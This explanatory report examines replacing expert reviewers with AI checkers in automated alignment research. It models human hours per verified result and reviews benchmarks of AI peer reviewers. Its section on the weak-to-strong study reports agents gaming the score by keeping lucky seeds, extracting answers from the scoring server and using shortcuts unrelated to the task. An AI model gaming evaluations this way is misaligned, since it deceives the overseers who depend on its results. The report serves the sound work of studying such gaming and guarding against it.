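# Replacing expert reviewers with AI checkers in automated alignment research

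## How automated alignment research works and why checking limits it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to find out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model in a new way or build a test for a fault such as dishonesty, then measure and write up the results. In automated alignment research, AI agents (language models that can write and run code for hours without step-by-step instructions) do part, and sometimes nearly all, of this work.

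A *generator* is an AI system that produces a piece of research, which may be a proposal, an experiment, code or a finished report. A *checker* is any AI system or program that decides, or helps decide, whether to accept that research. A *verified result* has passed a stated set of checks, though it may still be wrong. Human experts do most of the checking today, and they work no faster than before.

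METR, an outside evaluator, estimated how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

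### A research problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, describes one such pipeline. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the problem is of interest because the weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for future systems that will be more capable than the people who have to oversee them.

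The problem also has a convenient measure, the "performance gap recovered" or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of test items right, the student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

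Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, so that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. To get a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a total of 800 hours. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

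In the hypothetical example above, that is the difference between a student at 64.6% and one at 79.4%. Deciding whether to believe the 79.4% figure requires checks throughout the pipeline.

### From idea to acceptance

The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and their final scores were much lower, though still almost three times the human baseline.

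An expert who reviews a proposal asks whether the question is worth the computing time and whether the planned experiment could answer it. An AI checker could take over ranking proposals and removing near-duplicates. People are not very consistent at this job. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the labels. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the benchmark's designers looked for cases on which people agree.

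In the April study, nobody vetted individual ideas before the agents tried them, which was probably right for experiments that needed so few resources. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded principled did not work, and progress was much worse.

In the experiment stage, each agent wrote code and trained models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted findings to a forum shared by all nine agents. An expert reviewing this stage reads the code and looks for common faults, such as test answers leaking into the training data or a poorly tuned comparison method. A checker that reads code could do much of this. The researchers also built some of the checking into the environment. They removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and required agents to send their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.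 The server was itself a very simple checker that graded every submission without human review.

**Analysis.** Here the expert's job is to work out why a number went up. The agents did a fair amount of this themselves, and usually ran ablations (repeat runs with one component removed) to find which parts of a method mattered. They also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with the research problem:

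- On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On code, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and found which groups were more often right.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting values of a training run), kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next generation.
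- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction on a single test item, resubmitted, and watched whether the PGR rose or fell. Agents did this for the five items on which they were least certain.
- On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs against tests.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was very low, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. A greater worry for checker design is that some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on separate test sets of different or harder problems, which are a standard way to expose shortcuts. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score, which covers only the tricks people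 noticed. A checker that takes over analysis has to notice them too, including kinds that nobody has listed for it.

At the report stage, the generator states what it found. An expert compares each claim with the evidence, looks for missing comparisons, and objects where the wording is stronger than the result. Language models are obvious candidates for this kind of close reading. The published accounts of the April study contain a small discrepancy that such a reader should catch. Anthropic later tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, and its summary describes that method as their most effective. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers and identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well short of 0.97.

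**Acceptance.** Finally, somebody decides whether others may rely on the result. The 0.97 was not enough to settle this, because the agents could submit to the test set as many times as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made it closer to a practice set. They therefore took two methods the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and code, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves.

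| Where the method was tried | Best method | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR 0.94 | PGR 0.75 |
| Code | PGR 0.47 | worse than the weak teacher |

The best method's 0.47 on code was still about double the human baseline. This is better evidence than the headline score, since a method designed on chat data cannot have been built around the quirks of the mathematics and coding sets. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea, so the trial provides little evidence about the other methods. The result does fit their broader observation that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

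A checker could rerun the code and carry out transfer tests like these. The researchers still had to choose which tests would be convincing and decide how much a failure on code should count against a success on mathematics.

### Where the work moved

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic says more tentatively that evaluation could become the core bottleneck. It adds that any use of automated researchers will need tests the agents cannot tamper with and human inspection of both results and methods.

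The authors report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. Checking was quick partly because a server had already sorted good methods from bad, and people had put substantial effort into making its scores meaningful. For instance, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. This moved human work from reading results to building the test, which still leaked information about the answers. Checking could still limit research where no such test exists. The agents' methods remain understandable to people for now, but the authors expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if agents optimise only for a score.

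### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Most alignment problems have no metric like the PGR. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Raising the PGR on a fixed test set and writing code to run a specified experiment are both crisp. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. For example, when a model passes a set of honesty tests, calculating its score is a crisp task, but deciding whether that score is good evidence that the model will be honest elsewhere is a fuzzy one.

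Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is the case for many alignment tasks, which could leave errors that neither people nor agents detect. The problem arises because researchers cannot always directly measure what they care about. A team trying to make a model better at mathematics can test it on mathematics, but a team trying to establish that a powerful model will not cause serious harm cannot safely release it to find out. It instead studies substitutes, such as behavioural tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker systems, and someone has to judge what the results imply.

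Work that looks well defined also requires this judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Checking that the code ran correctly doesn't show whether the agent made these choices well.

It is debatable how much of the field is fuzzy in the troublesome sense. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment work. It looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, although he grants that it is harder to evaluate than a task with a numerical score. He worries more about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. The crisp part of the field is also growing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment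 Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could one day train agents to evaluate fuzzy work, but someone would first have to show that the methods carry over to tasks without a score.

For now, people still do most of the fuzzy work that matters. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents optimise against measures that people have chosen, while people set the directions and weigh the evidence as a whole. The April study fits this stage because human researchers had invented its measure, PGR, years before. In a later stage, agents would also propose the measures, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

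### How people review alignment research now

In their announcement, *An alignment journal*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, managing editors of a planned journal for the field, describe the human review that AI checkers might replace as fragmented. Some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers, and individual reviewers have little incentive to review well.

A later post in the same series, *An alignment journal*, on features and policies, describes the weaknesses of existing venues. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but they draw on a restricted pool of rushed and weakly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter poorly for quality. A great deal of alignment research therefore appears as preprints, company reports or posts on online forums. A few of these papers attract deep scrutiny, but work outside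 the most popular often lacks deep expert review. The April study, for example, appeared on Anthropic's research blog.

The new journal intends to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each, and its organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. That is a few per cent of the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical research paper costs to produce in the United States. Review would be a much larger share of the cost of automated research. Anthropic spent $18,000 on its nine agents, which produced at least five distinct methods that beat the human baseline on the chat data, at a cost of at most $3,600 per method. Human review at the journal's price would nearly double the cost of each result, though this comparison is rough because the $18,000 leaves out the time of the people who built the test environment. Review would also take longer than the research. The journal's draft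 payment scheme gives reviewers a nominal four weeks, while the agents finished in five days. The journal's initial plans don't include replications.

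## Counting human hours per verified result

Machine checking is cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, paid less than $1 a paper for AI reviews and had them all within a day. Expert time is scarce, so the useful measure is human hours per verified result. This is the total time people spend on checking, including building and auditing the checkers, divided by the number of results accepted.

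Eight inputs determine this figure. The values here are illustrative.

| Symbol | Input | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| N | candidates the generator produces | 100 |
| s | share of candidates that are sound | 0.6 |
| m | checker's miss rate (chance of passing a wrong result) | 0.3 |
| f | checker's false alarm rate (chance of rejecting a sound one) | 0.1 |
| a | share of acceptances that experts audit | 0.1 |
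| r | share of rejections that experts re-examine | 0 |
| h | expert hours per item examined | 4 |
| F | fixed hours for building and re-testing the checker | 0 |

The checker accepts most of the sound candidates and some of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest:

accepted = N × [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m]

Experts spend h hours on each item they examine, on top of the fixed hours:

human hours = F + h × (a × accepted + r × rejected)

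Assume for now that experts never err. They remove every wrong result in the audit sample and rescue every sound result among the rejections they re-examine, which leaves:

verified results = N × [s(1 − f) + rsf + (1 − a)(1 − s)m]

The last term in the brackets stands for wrong results that nobody caught. Hence:

hours per verified result = human hours / verified results

wrong share = N(1 − a)(1 − s)m / verified results

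### One hundred candidates, checked three ways

Without any AI checker, experts examine all 100 candidates. That takes 400 hours and yields the 60 sound results.

When the AI checker screens candidates before the experts see them, it passes 54 of the 60 sound candidates and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Experts then spend 264 hours examining those 66 and reject the 12 wrong ones. If the checker instead decides by itself and experts audit a tenth of what it accepts, on average they examine 6.6 results and remove 1.2 wrong ones.

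| Arrangement | Human hours | Verified results | Hours each | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 400 | 60 | 6.7 | 0 |
| AI filter, then experts | 264 | 54 | 4.9 | 0 |
| AI decides, 10% audit | 26.4 | 64.8 | 0.41 | 1 in 6 |

The filter saves about a quarter of the hours per result. A better filter would not save much more, because the hours per result cannot fall below h (four hours here) as long as an expert examines every accepted result. A large saving requires accepting results that no person has examined.

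A filter helps more when most candidates are bad. If only 10 of the 100 were sound, experts alone would need 40 hours per verified result, and the same filter would cut that to 16.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of conference reviewing. In the simulation, an AI gate turns back a fifth of submissions, researchers rank short summaries of the rest, and only the finalists get full reviews. Expert time falls from 6 hours per submission to 3.4. Most of the saving comes from the ranking stage, since expert time falls to 3.8 hours even without the AI gate. People still read every accepted paper in full.

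### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input in the arrangement where the AI decides.

| Change | Hours per verified result | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 17% |
| Audit half of acceptances | 2.2 | 10% |
| Each audit takes 8 hours | 0.81 | 17% |
| Miss rate falls to 0.03 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Miss rate rises to 1 | 0.42 | 40% |
| False alarm rate rises to 0.3 | 0.41 | 20% |
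| Only 10% of candidates are sound | 0.43 | 73% |
| Checker costs 400 fixed hours | 6.6 | 17% |

Human hours per verified result barely depend on how well the checker catches wrong candidates. With a checker that passes every wrong candidate, each verified result takes 0.42 hours, and with one that catches 97% of them, it takes 0.40. An organisation that reports only its hours saved could therefore run a useless checker without noticing. It also needs to report an estimate of the share of verified results that are wrong.

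The wrong share depends mostly on the miss rate and on how many candidates were sound to begin with. The ratio of wrong to sound results, when nobody re-examines rejections, is:

wrong : sound = (1 − a) × (1 − s)/s × m/(1 − f)

In the example this comes to 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.2, which is one wrong result for every five sound ones. The middle factor grows quickly when good candidates are rare. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project that ran AI screening and then expert evaluation on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and ended with 13 useful outcomes. According to the survey, 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were answers already in the literature and the database's labels may be out of date. But if only 13 in 700 of a generator's candidates were sound, about 94% of the results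 the example checker accepted would be wrong, even after a 10% audit.

Fixed hours matter when the batch is small. Spending 400 hours to build and test a checker cancels nearly all the time saved on 100 candidates, but adds less than four minutes per result on 10,000. Teams also have to repeat some of the testing whenever the generator or checker changes, so a checker takes fewer human hours per result than the formula first suggests if it handles one stable kind of task, and more if the work changes constantly.

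Re-examining rejections is an inefficient way to get more results. In the example, only 6 of the 34 candidates the checker rejects are sound, so experts spend about 23 hours for each sound one they recover. Re-examination makes sense mainly to measure the false alarm rate, or when a rejected idea might be unusually valuable.

### When experts also make mistakes

Suppose experts pass 10% of wrong results and reject 10% of sound ones. Working alone, they now accept 58 results, of which 4 (7%) are wrong. When the AI decides, 17% of accepted results are still wrong, so the gap has narrowed. If experts missed 30% of errors, as the checker does, they would spend 400 hours and 18% of the results they accepted would be wrong, slightly worse than the AI with its small audit.

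The filter looks better under this assumption. If the expert and the checker err independently, the filter reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong from 7% to 2.4%, because it removes many wrong candidates before an expert can accept them.

Expert mistakes also distort audits. Before any audit, 18% of the results the checker accepts are wrong. Experts with these error rates would report 25%, because they would count some sound results as wrong.

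Few people have measured how often experts err on alignment research. In machine learning more broadly, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same sample of papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues recount that both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. These experiments measured disagreement about which papers to accept, not how often reviewers miss errors, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that experts are perfect reviewers.

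Experts may also do worse on AI-generated work than on human work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that agents may make mistakes a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

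### How long a review takes

The example's four hours is a guess, as are most published figures for review time. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper conference review takes two hours. At that rate, three reviews for each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 would have taken about 184,000 expert hours, three-quarters of them on papers the conference rejected.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how long scientists took to assess reviews, rather than write them. Its 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, or 5.7 hours per paper and nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, if an AI checker attaches 15 criticisms to a report, an expert would need well over two hours to decide which are right. A checker that comments on everything can therefore raise the human hours needed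 per verified result.

Pay rates give another rough estimate of review time. Chen and colleagues, who set agents to work on ten measurable alignment failures, paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The planned alignment journal wants to pay each reviewer $500 to $2,000, which would buy about 3 to 13 hours at that rate. Four hours is therefore towards the low end, and would be a lower estimate still if the expert had to rerun the experiment.

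A four-hour check at $150 an hour costs $600. The agents in the same study cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, and a team of five working for up to 48 hours produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem. Model fees were therefore at most about $6.40 a method. Even if computing adds several times that amount, checking a method by hand would cost far more than producing it.

Chen and colleagues tried to make their agents' work quicker to read. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. This should lower h, but an expert who reads only the paper is relying on the monitor to catch any mismatch with the code.

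### What happens when output outruns review

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of output that an organisation can check. If g is the share of checking that machines can do mechanically, then:

share checked = g + (1 − g) × (human capacity / human work required)

The share of output that gets checked cannot exceed 1. In Gan's example, machines check 20% of the output and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share drops to 40%. The formula does not measure how well the output is checked.

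Software companies have already run into this limit. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

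| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If machines cannot substitute for a commented review at all, Gan's formula gives 39% × 1.5 / 3.1 = 19%, which is close to the middle row. The match may be partly luck, since the company was also choosing to route more work to automation. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. The share of acceptances that people properly examined fell by almost half because reviewers ran out of time, rather than because anyone had worked out how much review was enough.

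The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-authored changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they claim no more than that because these measures miss untraced defects, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. The evidence is weaker still as a guide to alignment research. Bad code often breaks something and gets reversed, but a mistaken conclusion that a model is honest may produce no visible failure until the model is in a position to do harm.

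Academic reviewing shows a milder version of the same strain. At ICLR, another machine learning conference, the number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021, according to Gan, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers have become less confident. In computer security, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had used an AI model to find more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. Progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

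Martin Monperrus argues in an opinion essay that people should not check work produced by AI, because human review turns into rubber-stamping at machine volumes. The silent approvals in He and colleagues' data support his claim about rubber-stamping. His remedy would reduce human hours, but the share of results that are wrong would then depend on the AI checker's miss rate.

### Six months and 15,600 expert hours

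Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its competitors and decides to spend the lead on alignment research. It has fifteen experts who can check results full-time, which at 40 hours a week for 26 weeks is 15,600 hours. Using the values from the 100-candidate example:

| Arrangement | Candidates needed | Verified results | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 3,900 | about 2,300 | 0 |
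| AI filter, then experts | 5,900 | about 3,200 | 0 |
| AI decides, 10% audit | 59,000 | about 38,000 | about 6,400 |

Letting the AI decide gives the developer sixteen times as many verified results, but 6,400 of them are wrong and nobody knows which. The developer also needs 59,000 candidates for the AI to check, and at that scale something other than review may limit output.

Computing power would not be the limit for small experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for about half an hour on one GPU, the type of processor used for AI training. At that rate, seven GPUs running continuously could train 59,000 candidates in six months, not counting evaluation time. But the failures of interest may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, as Chen and colleagues expect for harder problems. If each candidate needed eight GPUs for a week, the developer would have to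 dedicate about 18,000 GPUs for the full six months. Compute was also the most common worry about limits in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), raised in eleven interviews.

A shortage of ideas is harder to quantify. On problems with a score, Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from an experienced researcher's idea did not improve their results. However, the agents tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, 98% of their methods used the same basic training technique. Many of the 38,000 results would presumably be variations on a few ideas, and worth less than the same number of distinct results.

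In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks the main shortage is of well-posed questions. For example, somebody has to define deception precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing. In March he expected AI to help with this as a brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling the pace, but not to replace human judgement within 18 months. The finding about human ideas does not contradict him, because people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks in that study.

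Even if experiments and ideas hold up, people still have to use the results. Arbuzov and colleagues allow six minutes for a researcher to read and rank a short summary of a paper. At that rate, summaries of 38,000 results would take about 3,800 hours, a quarter of the developer's expert time, not counting the time to make decisions. Errors also compound. If a decision depends on ten results and each has a one in six chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 16%. This assumes the errors are independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that misjudging how strongly errors are correlated could make an overall safety assessment badly overconfident, even when the individual results are correct.

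### Is capability the constraint?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, challenges the hope behind this kind of plan, which it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. The claim is that progress is limited by how capable AI is, and so will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers are the main obstacle.

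The accounting supports part of this. More capable generators produce more candidates, but they do not add expert hours or set up an audit. If building and testing a checker fully occupies the developer's experts for the first two months of its lead, its output falls from 38,000 results to about 25,500. A developer that had done this work beforehand would avoid that loss.

But capability also affects the miss rate, and on that point the paper's title seems too strong. Cutting the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.03 would reduce the number of wrong results from 6,400 to fewer than 800, with no extra expert time. To get the same share of wrong results with the original checker, experts would have to audit 91% of acceptances. The six months would then yield only about 3,600 results, a shortfall that no plausible amount of hiring would make up.

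Both checkers require about 0.4 human hours per result, so the developer can't tell from the hours which one it has. On crisp tasks, it can test the checker on results whose correctness is already known, so better AI should lead fairly directly to a larger amount of sound research. On fuzzy tasks, experts may disagree about which results are wrong. A more capable generator could then add thousands of accepted results without anyone being able to estimate what share of them are wrong.

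## AI reviewers that look for errors in a finished report

Researchers have to measure a checker's miss rate directly. Most measurements so far are of AI reviewers, which are language models that read a finished report and comment on it as a journal referee would.

### How an AI reviewer is set up

In the simplest arrangement, a person gives a model the report and one sentence asking for a referee's review. The model cannot compare the report with what actually happened unless someone also supplies the code, the raw data and the failed runs.

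More elaborate reviewers have tools and longer instructions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the system that read every full-review paper at the AAAI-26 conference. The system assesses a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It can run Python code to test the paper's mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims, and revises it.

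*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) instead lets the model choose what to read next. As it reads, the model keeps a log of its open questions and of the claims in the paper under review, and marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log, so an expert who doubts a criticism can look up the passage behind it.

A developer still needs a way to turn the resulting list of comments into a decision. It can ask the model for a score or recommendation, apply a fixed rule such as rejecting any report with a confirmed major error, or pass the comments to a person, as AAAI-26 did with AI reviews that contained no scores or recommendations.

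### Planted errors and clean copies

Ordinary papers make a poor test of a reviewer because nobody has a complete list of their faults, so researchers plant errors. They change or delete something in a real paper and see whether the reviewer's comments mention it. They can also submit the unaltered paper to see how often the reviewer complains without cause.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did both with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all more recent than the training data of the models they tested. A language model wrote the edits, and a program confirmed that each one changed a single passage and left a document that still compiled. Every paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy normally contained four errors, one of each type. This gave 357 errors in total, at three levels of severity. The mildest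 and the most severe looked like this:

| Type of error | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | a quoted value is slightly off | the cited conclusion is reversed |
| Numbers | the abstract and body differ in the last digit | percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | a minor term has the wrong sign | units or array shapes do not match |
| General | a typo | the abstract contradicts the body |

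Three models from different companies then compared each review with the record of planted errors and voted on which errors the review had found. They were unanimous 93.5% of the time, though a person checked their work on only one paper. Clean copies were harder to score because there was no answer key. When the judges had to decide whether a complaint about something other than a planted error was justified, the correlation between their votes was only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.9 for planted errors.

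### Models, prompts and tools

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewers. Six consisted of a single request to one of three models, with either a one-sentence prompt or a 978-line prompt. Two used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, one with each of those prompts. Three were publicly available reviewing systems, and the last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each of the main reviewers found. The columns for individual error types cover the machine learning papers.

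| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Maths | General | All, machine learning | All, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 | 61 |
| Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 | 71 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 58 | 84 | 78 | 69 | 72 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 29 | 80 | 78 | 69 | 64 | 61 |
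| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 27 | 58 | 62 | 58 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 13 | 56 | 40 | 67 | 44 | 37 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 16 | 42 | 24 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 0 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 11 | 12 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 percentage points apart on both sets of papers. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 19% of verified results would be wrong with GPT-5.5 and 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This assumes that every wrong result contains one such error and that the checker rejects a report whenever it finds the error.

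The long prompt helped the weaker models most. On the machine learning papers, it raised Gemini's detection rate by 40 percentage points, Claude's by 28 and GPT-5.5's by 17. Two small open models that other researchers had trained on conference reviews found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field of their training data. Fang and colleagues similarly found that two small models trained to reproduce reviews caught only 2% and 5% of planted logical errors. Training small models on reviews apparently does not teach them to find errors.

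Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, but the ranking of systems was much the same at every severity level, and the three strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Severity here means how visible an error is, with little bearing on how much damage it does. A wrong sign that reverses a conclusion and a typo that no reader would care about both count as subtle. The detection rate is therefore only a rough guide to how often a system misses a wrong result.

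With the long prompt, letting Claude run code raised its detection of numerical errors in astrophysics papers from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. It made no significant difference on the machine learning papers, which contain fewer equations. With the short prompt, Claude with code access did slightly worse than the same model given a single request. In the astrophysics runs, it ran no code with the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 scripts with the long one.

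Even then it never fetched a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical always fetches the papers cited for a selection of key claims, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, probably because the models were already well trained on that literature. A developer that relies on a particular check should therefore make it compulsory, especially for recent or obscure work.

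Skepthical combines models from three companies with computer algebra and takes about 24 minutes to review a typical 12-page paper. The added complexity helped surprisingly little, since GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the long prompt scored within two points of it on both sets of papers.

**False positives.** For most systems, few complaints about the clean copies were baseless. Excluding the two small open models, the judges found fewer than 9% of each system's comments on the astrophysics papers clearly false. On the machine learning papers, the figure was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the long prompt. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine learning papers, the judges rejected 67% of the stronger systems' complaints about mathematics, compared with 3% of general complaints.

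These figures are shares of comments, not of papers, so they don't give the false alarm rate. Skepthical made 99 definite complaints about the 15 clean machine learning papers, and only four of those complaints were clearly false. Most of the others identified real faults in the originals, though often minor ones. A rule that rejected any paper with a justified complaint would accept almost none, so the decision has to depend on how serious each fault is.

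### Missing information

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error that ranged from faulty statistics to measures that fail to capture the intended concept. The models found almost all the errors in his first attempt, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. An AI judge matched the models' comments to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked some of the results.

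| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
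| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services. The table covers only 100 errors, so small differences mean little, but the best system's miss rate of 29% is close to the 30% assumed in the earlier example. Running the same model again found nothing new. Pooling all the systems raised the number of errors found to 93, so the errors they miss overlap only in part. Refine.ink found the most errors that the best single model had missed, but it cost about $8.77 per error, compared with four cents for GPT-5.5.

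All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the one that worked, so a careful referee would have asked about them.

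Automated alignment research can have the same fault. Some agents in Wen and colleagues' April study kept the luckiest of many seeds. If a report on such a result leaves out the number of seeds, it contains no false statement for a reviewer to find. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring every report to state how many runs, seeds and submissions it took to get the result. A blank field is much easier to notice than a missing sentence, though somebody still has to compare the answers with the logs.

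### AI reviews against paid experts

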